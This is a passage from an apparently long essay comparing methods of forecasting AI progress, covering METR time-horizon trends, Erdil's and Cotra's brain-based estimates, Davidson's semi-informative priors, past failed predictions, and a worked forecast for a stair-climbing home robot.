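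A two-point line is the weakest kind of trend, and this one started from a model well ahead of its time. But the forecast missed mainly because reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Over 15 months, a forecaster with a short record can overlook a new method almost as completely as one who works from a list of mechanisms, because an invention can't affect the trend's slope until it appears in the record.

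Starting from GPT-5 and adding 0.55 units a year, the fitted trend gives a horizon of about 38 hours in November 2026, or 24 to 66 hours across the range for the yearly gain. METR's result of 27 hours is near the low end of that range. The fitted trend came closer to it than METR's own 2025 trend, which had pointed to seven hours. But the newer forecast had the advantage of data that already included reasoning models, and of a conversion fitted to METR's earlier tasks, so one success of this kind shouldn't count for too much. Continued to October 2028, the same trend gives a horizon of 17 weeks. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and warn that it takes no account of what drives the trend.

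### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to include one of those drivers, AI's contribution to AI research. It mainly forecasts when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. The group calls an AI that capable a superhuman AI researcher.

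In August 2026 the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. By 10 November every member thought it would probably come in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest single reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. From this, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 per cent.

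The group then extended several separate trends.

| What the group extended | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

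The full model gives the earliest date because it lets AI speed up the research that produces better AI. When the group also required its runs to match a much smaller 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later again.

The four dates are less independent than they look, because the evidence behind them comes largely from one or two companies' reports about themselves. A forecast that moves by more than a year in three months was also too confident either before or after the move. The episode does support the weaker claim that if AI is now speeding up its own development, forecasts based on either a constant doubling time or a list of today's mechanisms will give dates that are too late.

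### Objections to the curves

Even benchmarks made up of long tasks can become too easy to measure the limits of new models. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly on evidence that Anthropic had shared. This uses the trend to help interpret the measurement, when measurements should be used to establish the trend. Fixing the problem requires a new set of tasks, whose scores must again be linked to those from the old set. Costa calculates that detecting whether a new set has stretched the scale by 10 per cent would take around 30 models measured on both sets, compared with the seven METR had when it last changed sets.

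Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same points, and it matched the data available at the time more closely than METR's exponential did. Their curve was steepest in June 2025, when the best horizons were about two hours. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so theirs implied a ceiling of about four hours, which models have since far exceeded.

Ge and colleagues' second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting, and that it flattens after the last. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend means predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, which they consider plausible given the past decade but not guaranteed. A critic and a defender of the trend can therefore agree about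 the past and disagree only about whether someone will find the next technology in time. A related prediction in the early 2026 article was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow as fast. METR had found no slowdown by November 2026, though the prediction extends through 2027.

A third problem is that the measure may rise steadily while what people care about does not. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software, machine learning and computer security, and a two-hour task is one that would take a newcomer to the project two hours. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons at very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several powers of ten across all paid work.

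Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, models completed real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The gap had also grown since June, which is more serious because it means that the real trend is slower, whereas a constant gap would only shift the date of a forecast.

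The chart may understate what AI can do, because employees may hand over tasks that no system could complete, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be ahead of both companies. But a separate test had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, even the two that lead Epoch AI's index. So METR's trend is good evidence about work with checkable answers, but weak evidence about when a company could operate without staff.

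### An extrapolation from experts' impressions

Robin Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) is an example of extrapolating without any measure of progress. Hanson, who had worked in AI before becoming an economist, judged that the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He asked a few others with twenty years' experience at a conference on probabilistic reasoning, and they roughly agreed. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson concluded that at least a century probably remained.

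Hanson's rate has already proved too low, though the century isn't over. At that rate, AI should have covered 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance in fourteen years. In that time, machines learned to label photographs and matched human translators in many languages, and a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can say exactly what percentage this progress amounts to, but a single-figure estimate is hard to defend.

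Hanson's forecast took the form of a trend extrapolation but had almost no measurements behind it. The experts gave impressions from memory, and "distance to human level" has no units in which two of them could check each other's estimates. They also came from one part of AI, while the progress came from neural networks, which were outside their speciality. Their answers covered a single twenty-year step, from which Hanson had to project between 9 and 19 more. With m equal to 1, the drift term dominates Farmer and Lafond's formula, and K can't be estimated, because a single change doesn't show how much changes vary. The forecast did allow for unknown inventions in principle, but it assumed they would be as modest as the ones the experts remembered.

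### Tasks on which every system scores zero

The random walk uses a logarithmic scale, and zero has no logarithm. Until some system has scored above zero on a task, the forecaster has no trend to extend, even if AI is improving quickly elsewhere. The score also doesn't show any progress below the threshold. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on the FrontierMath problems, although GPT-2 is much better.

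Their common scale helps a little, because easier benchmarks show models approaching the hard one. But they think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still score close to zero. Using those estimates to predict when models will succeed would give dates that are too late.

Finer grading can sometimes show a trend that pass-or-fail grading misses. In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use. On the graded scale, though, every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". That is an improvement, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a rate.

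Nobody tracks even that kind of score for robots climbing the stairs of unfamiliar houses. Scaling laws don't help, since they relate a language model's prediction error to its size. A trend forecaster must either make no forecast or assume the rate of progress of another technology, and choosing that technology takes a judgement about mechanisms.

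## Estimating the odds of mechanisms not yet found

When there is no trend to extend, a forecaster can still try to estimate how hard a task is. Erdil recommended this in March 2025 for any forecast more than a few years ahead. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he expects most of AI's economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet, and he thinks extrapolation will badly underestimate progress on those.

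One of Erdil's examples is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that language models could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would be worth the cost for about 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. It would make those tasks about 15 per cent cheaper, and 15 per cent of 4.6 per cent is about 0.7 per cent. Erdil calls this reasonable for better language models, but he expects that within ten years AI will gain many abilities that language models lacked. In effect, Acemoglu applied the proven-mechanisms rule to a whole economy, so his figure is a decent lower bound but a poor central forecast.

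### The brain as an existence proof

Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which can already do the tasks in question. Whatever the brain needs should be enough for a machine that uses it equally well. He lists four requirements.

1. A computer that performs about 10^15 operations (single additions or multiplications) a second, which is roughly the usual estimate for the brain.
2. About 10^24 operations of training, because a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
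3. A learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The size of the human genome implies that it takes up much less than 100 megabytes. Evolution must have found it with much less than 10^45 operations, because physics limits how much useful computing could have happened in the history of life.
4. As much training data as a person takes in while growing up.

On most tasks, developers already have everything they need except the algorithm. Erdil concludes that where machines still trail people, their algorithms are worse than the brain's, and that the forecast depends on how much computing it will take to find better ones. Nobody knows how much, so he assumes the amount is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude (factor of ten) between what developers have used so far and 10^45.

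He puts the total so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations. From 10^30, 15 orders of magnitude remain. He expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of the 15, or 20 per cent. He halves this in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

Erdil suspects that 10 per cent is too low. Developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, and they can spread the cost of training a model over every copy they run.

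### How much the assumptions matter

Changing the numbers within reason makes surprisingly little difference.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| Erdil's figures, starting from 10^30 | 20% |
| Developers have used only 10^26 operations so far | 16% |
| Evolution needed only 10^41 operations | 27% |
| Computing grows a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold | 13% |

But this stability comes from the method. If a probability is spread evenly over about 15 orders of magnitude, almost any three of them will contain about a fifth of it. The result depends mainly on assuming that even spread, which Erdil does only because he has no easy way to narrow the range. Researchers, unlike evolution, don't search blindly, which should make the lower totals more likely. But developers have presumably spent most of their computing on training and running models rather than on trying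 new kinds of algorithm, so they may have searched less than their total computing suggests.

A backtest doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that training computation had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010. The largest models of 2022 took roughly 10^24 operations to train, so those of 2010 took about 10^14. If the whole field had used between 10^14 and 10^19 operations by 2010, Erdil's method would have given researchers about a one-in-three chance of matching the brain's algorithms by 2022, or one in six after halving. Researchers didn't match them, but at those odds failure was the more likely outcome.

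The argument is weaker for robots than for software. A developer can download more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, but no comparable record exists of what people feel through their hands and feet. The brain also doesn't prove that engineers can build a cheap, safe body. Erdil allows for part of this, since he expects AI to catch up first where it has the most data and where evolution has had the least time to give people efficient algorithms. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to come before perception and movement, and he used this argument to dispute a 2023 study that treated scientific skills as protection against language models. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support him on this point.

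### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra had already used the brain for a much more elaborate forecast in 2020, in a draft report of over 200 pages for Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a *transformative* model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six guesses at how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and called them *biological anchors*.

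| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs by the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs on as much computing as a brain, learning from tasks that take up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same computing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
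| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks that take up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks that take up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

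She then estimated when somebody could pay for that much computation. She expected training methods to become twice as efficient every two to three years and the price of computing to halve every two and a half. She also expected spending to double every two years from 2025, up to 1 per cent of the world's largest economy's output. These assumptions gave about an 8 per cent chance by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

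The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and blamed most of the error on her estimate of how fast training methods would improve. She had expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 per cent. When cheaper chips and larger budgets are also counted, developers' effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

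A crude version of her model shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap from 2020 takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 11 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 revision of the full model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

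Cotra took her rate mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 70 per cent a year. She lowered it because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow, well-measured goal than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. But progress was much faster on the most advanced models, where more gains remained to be found. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

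Better training methods are largely inventions that nobody could have named in 2020. By allowing for them, Cotra left some room for unknown mechanisms, which the proven-mechanisms rule would have excluded, but she did not leave enough.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that comparisons with the brain can't predict when human-level AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use electricity too differently from brains for that comparison to be useful, and he thinks the same is true of how they use computation.

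His best evidence is a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Moravec expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. His hardware forecast was almost exactly right, but his AI forecast failed because AI also depended on what researchers knew, which he had no way to graph.

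The 20-watt argument weakens Erdil's case less than Cotra's. He uses evolution only to set an upper limit, and something can prove that a goal is reachable even if it doesn't work the way a machine does. But his 20 per cent also depends on how he spreads the probability below that limit, and the objection applies fully to that step.

Yudkowsky also argued that better methods do more than reduce the computation a task needs. If training methods became twice as efficient every two to three years, programmers using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which nobody believes. Some inventions make possible what older methods couldn't do at any affordable price, and a smooth efficiency curve misses them.

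His own guess about mechanisms turned out badly. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would level off not very far above GPT-3. Models have gone much further, although developers also added trial-and-error training. Alexander credits him with rightly expecting AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, because either deep learning would pay off early or researchers would find something better in the meantime. This is the two-route formula in words, and so far the progress has come from the known route.

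Yudkowsky also quoted a joke attributed to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050. The match proves little by itself, but a reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used the right efficiency rate, other inputs would have changed until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had based the rate on the only study of its kind and had little room to adjust it. Cotra did know of a second study, but most of it predated deep learning and she set it aside. The reader pointed out that when she later brought her median forward to 2040, she changed about five other things, so she must have had some room.

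Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports another weakness that the commenter David Schneider-Joseph noticed. Cotra had guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000. But at the 30 per cent yearly improvement she assumed, algorithms should have become about 190 times more efficient by 2020, so the two answers can't both be right.

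### A hazard rate from past effort

Tom Davidson, who also wrote for Open Philanthropy, used a method that does not rely on the brain. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in, and that nobody has yet built a machine that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

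The mathematician Laplace supplied a rule for such cases. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 AI research had failed for 64 years, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 was about 20 per cent. But the same rule gives AI a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in its first year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore chooses the first-year chance, 1/X, by judgement. In the simplest version, the chance of success within the next k years is then

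P = k / (X + n − 1 + k).

Davidson favours an X between 100 and 1,000. The chance by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 per cent, with X at 300, and 9 per cent with X at 100. With X at 300, sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who thinks success by 2036 is very unlikely must therefore have other reasons, such as believing that the problem was always going to take many centuries.

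The estimate rises if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in effort instead of a calendar year, because effort has been growing quickly. Measuring effort in researchers' working years gives 8 per cent, and measuring it in computation gives 15 per cent. Davidson combined the versions, gave some weight to the possibility that the goal is impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

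Davidson acknowledges that much of this is judgement. The first-year chance matters more than any other input, and it comes from comparing AI with loosely similar cases, such as ambitious but feasible goals that a serious field of science has set itself. The method also deliberately ignores how well AI currently works. It gives a reasonable starting point for a technology forecasters know almost nothing about, but by 2026 people knew much more about language models, so the method suits them less well than it suits home robots.

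### Breakthroughs that didn't arrive

The founders of AI assumed future breakthroughs would come, and for decades they were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early predictions and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for such machines to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

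Suppose Good meant an even chance by 1978, at a constant hazard rate. That works out at about 4.3 per cent a year, and the chance of still waiting in 2026 would be one in 16. Erdil's 20 per cent by the end of 2030 comes to nearly 4 per cent a year, so somebody who applied his unhalved rate in 1962 would have spent 64 years being disappointed. (Erdil could fairly reply that nobody in 1962 had anything like the brain's computing power.)

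Critics often exaggerate how foolish early AI researchers were. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the article was full of errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, while 42 per cent correctly expected them to take more than 50. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that success would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and between five and 500 years. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots.

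First-principles reasoning has had successes too. The writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out about 19 years early how three satellites could relay signals around almost the whole world, an example given in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). The article acknowledges that it picked its examples to make a point, and that the failures might look much worse. Clarke's satellites, like Tsiolkovsky's rocket, show that reasoning from physics can establish feasibility, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting when an invention will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its calibration against, and calls for outsiders to test the influential models based on computation.

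### How Erdil's and Patel's dates moved

Forecasters' dates have moved a lot even without such checks. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil why automating all remote work should take another 30 years. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who was debating him, put that chance above 50 per cent.

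Patel shifted his forecast further and faster. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and he expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen AI progress rapidly in subjects where a computer can check the answer, above all mathematics, and concluded that it would make similar progress in AI research.

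A reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that this was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had himself spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness.

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that known methods can achieve more in mathematics than most people thought. They are weaker evidence about inventions in other fields, though they make it more likely that AI will help find some. A mathematical proof takes little effort to check, but a robot learning to climb stairs may fall and need repairs. Simulations avoid the repairs but leave out much of what makes a real house difficult for a robot.

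### A worked forecast for a home robot

One example is a robot on sale that can enter an unfamiliar, cluttered house and climb its steps without remote control. Forecasting it requires three inputs, and the values below are illustrative.

The first is the hazard rate of the known route, in which somebody combines wheeled home robots, four-legged climbers and current training methods into a machine that works reliably. Most of the parts exist, and Erdil expects robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. But nobody has built such a machine in the years Brooks has been watching. A rate of 8 per cent a year, which implies about a 55 per cent chance within ten years, seems a fair compromise.

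The second is the hazard rate of a method nobody has found yet, which each of the earlier approaches can help to estimate.

- Erdil's halved figure, 10 per cent by the end of 2030, comes to just under 2 per cent a year. It applies to human-level AI in general. A home robot needs much less intelligence than that, but it also needs a body.
- Davidson's formula gives about 1.9 per cent for the next year, if serious work began with MIT's door-opening robot in 2004 and X is 30.
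- McCarthy's range of five to 500 years from 1978, spread evenly on a log scale as Erdil would spread it, leaves about an 8 per cent chance for the next ten years, or 0.8 per cent a year.

The forecast uses 2 per cent. The third input is the reliability offset, L, which the forecast sets at five years. Brooks's rule of thumb implies ten years just to reach 99.9 per cent reliability, while an eager company might start selling after two.

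If h is the known route's rate and u the new route's, the chance of a product within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−(h + u) × (t − L)),

or zero if t is less than L. For the end of 2036, ten years away, this is 1 − e^(−0.10 × 5), or 39 per cent. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Values tried | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% a year, 2% a year, 5 years | 39% | 78% |
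| Known route | 3% to 15% a year | 22% to 57% | 53% to 92% |
| New route | 1% to 10% a year | 36% to 59% | 74% to 93% |
| Delay | 10 years to 2 years | 0% to 55% | 63% to 83% |

The delay between a demonstration and a product matters most for the 2036 estimate. A forecaster who is unsure of the delay and gives equal weight to two, five and ten years should lower that estimate from 39 to about 31 per cent. By 2046 even a slow developer would have had time to turn a demonstration into a product, so the known route matters most for that year.

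Leaving out the chance of an unknown method lowers the 2036 figure only from 39 to 33 per cent, because the known route already has a fair chance. The strict version of the proven-mechanisms rule would lead to a much larger error. With no demonstration on the list, the forecast would be zero, and most of that error would come from ignoring parts that already exist.

The new route becomes important if Patel is right. AI that matches the best researchers could raise the route's rate to 10 per cent a year or well beyond. It might also speed up the known route, but nobody has worked out by how much. Epoch AI's article argues that people have thought hard about how capable such AI will be but hardly at all about how long it would need to develop any particular technology. It suggests choosing a technology, assuming a definite number and quality of AI workers, and estimating the time from there.

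The formula also treats the two routes as independent, although both need motors, batteries and a frame that won't hurt anyone when the robot falls. If Brooks's doubts about the safety of walking robots justify even a one-in-four chance that nobody builds a safe enough one in time, the estimate falls from 39 per cent to about 30, however good the software is.
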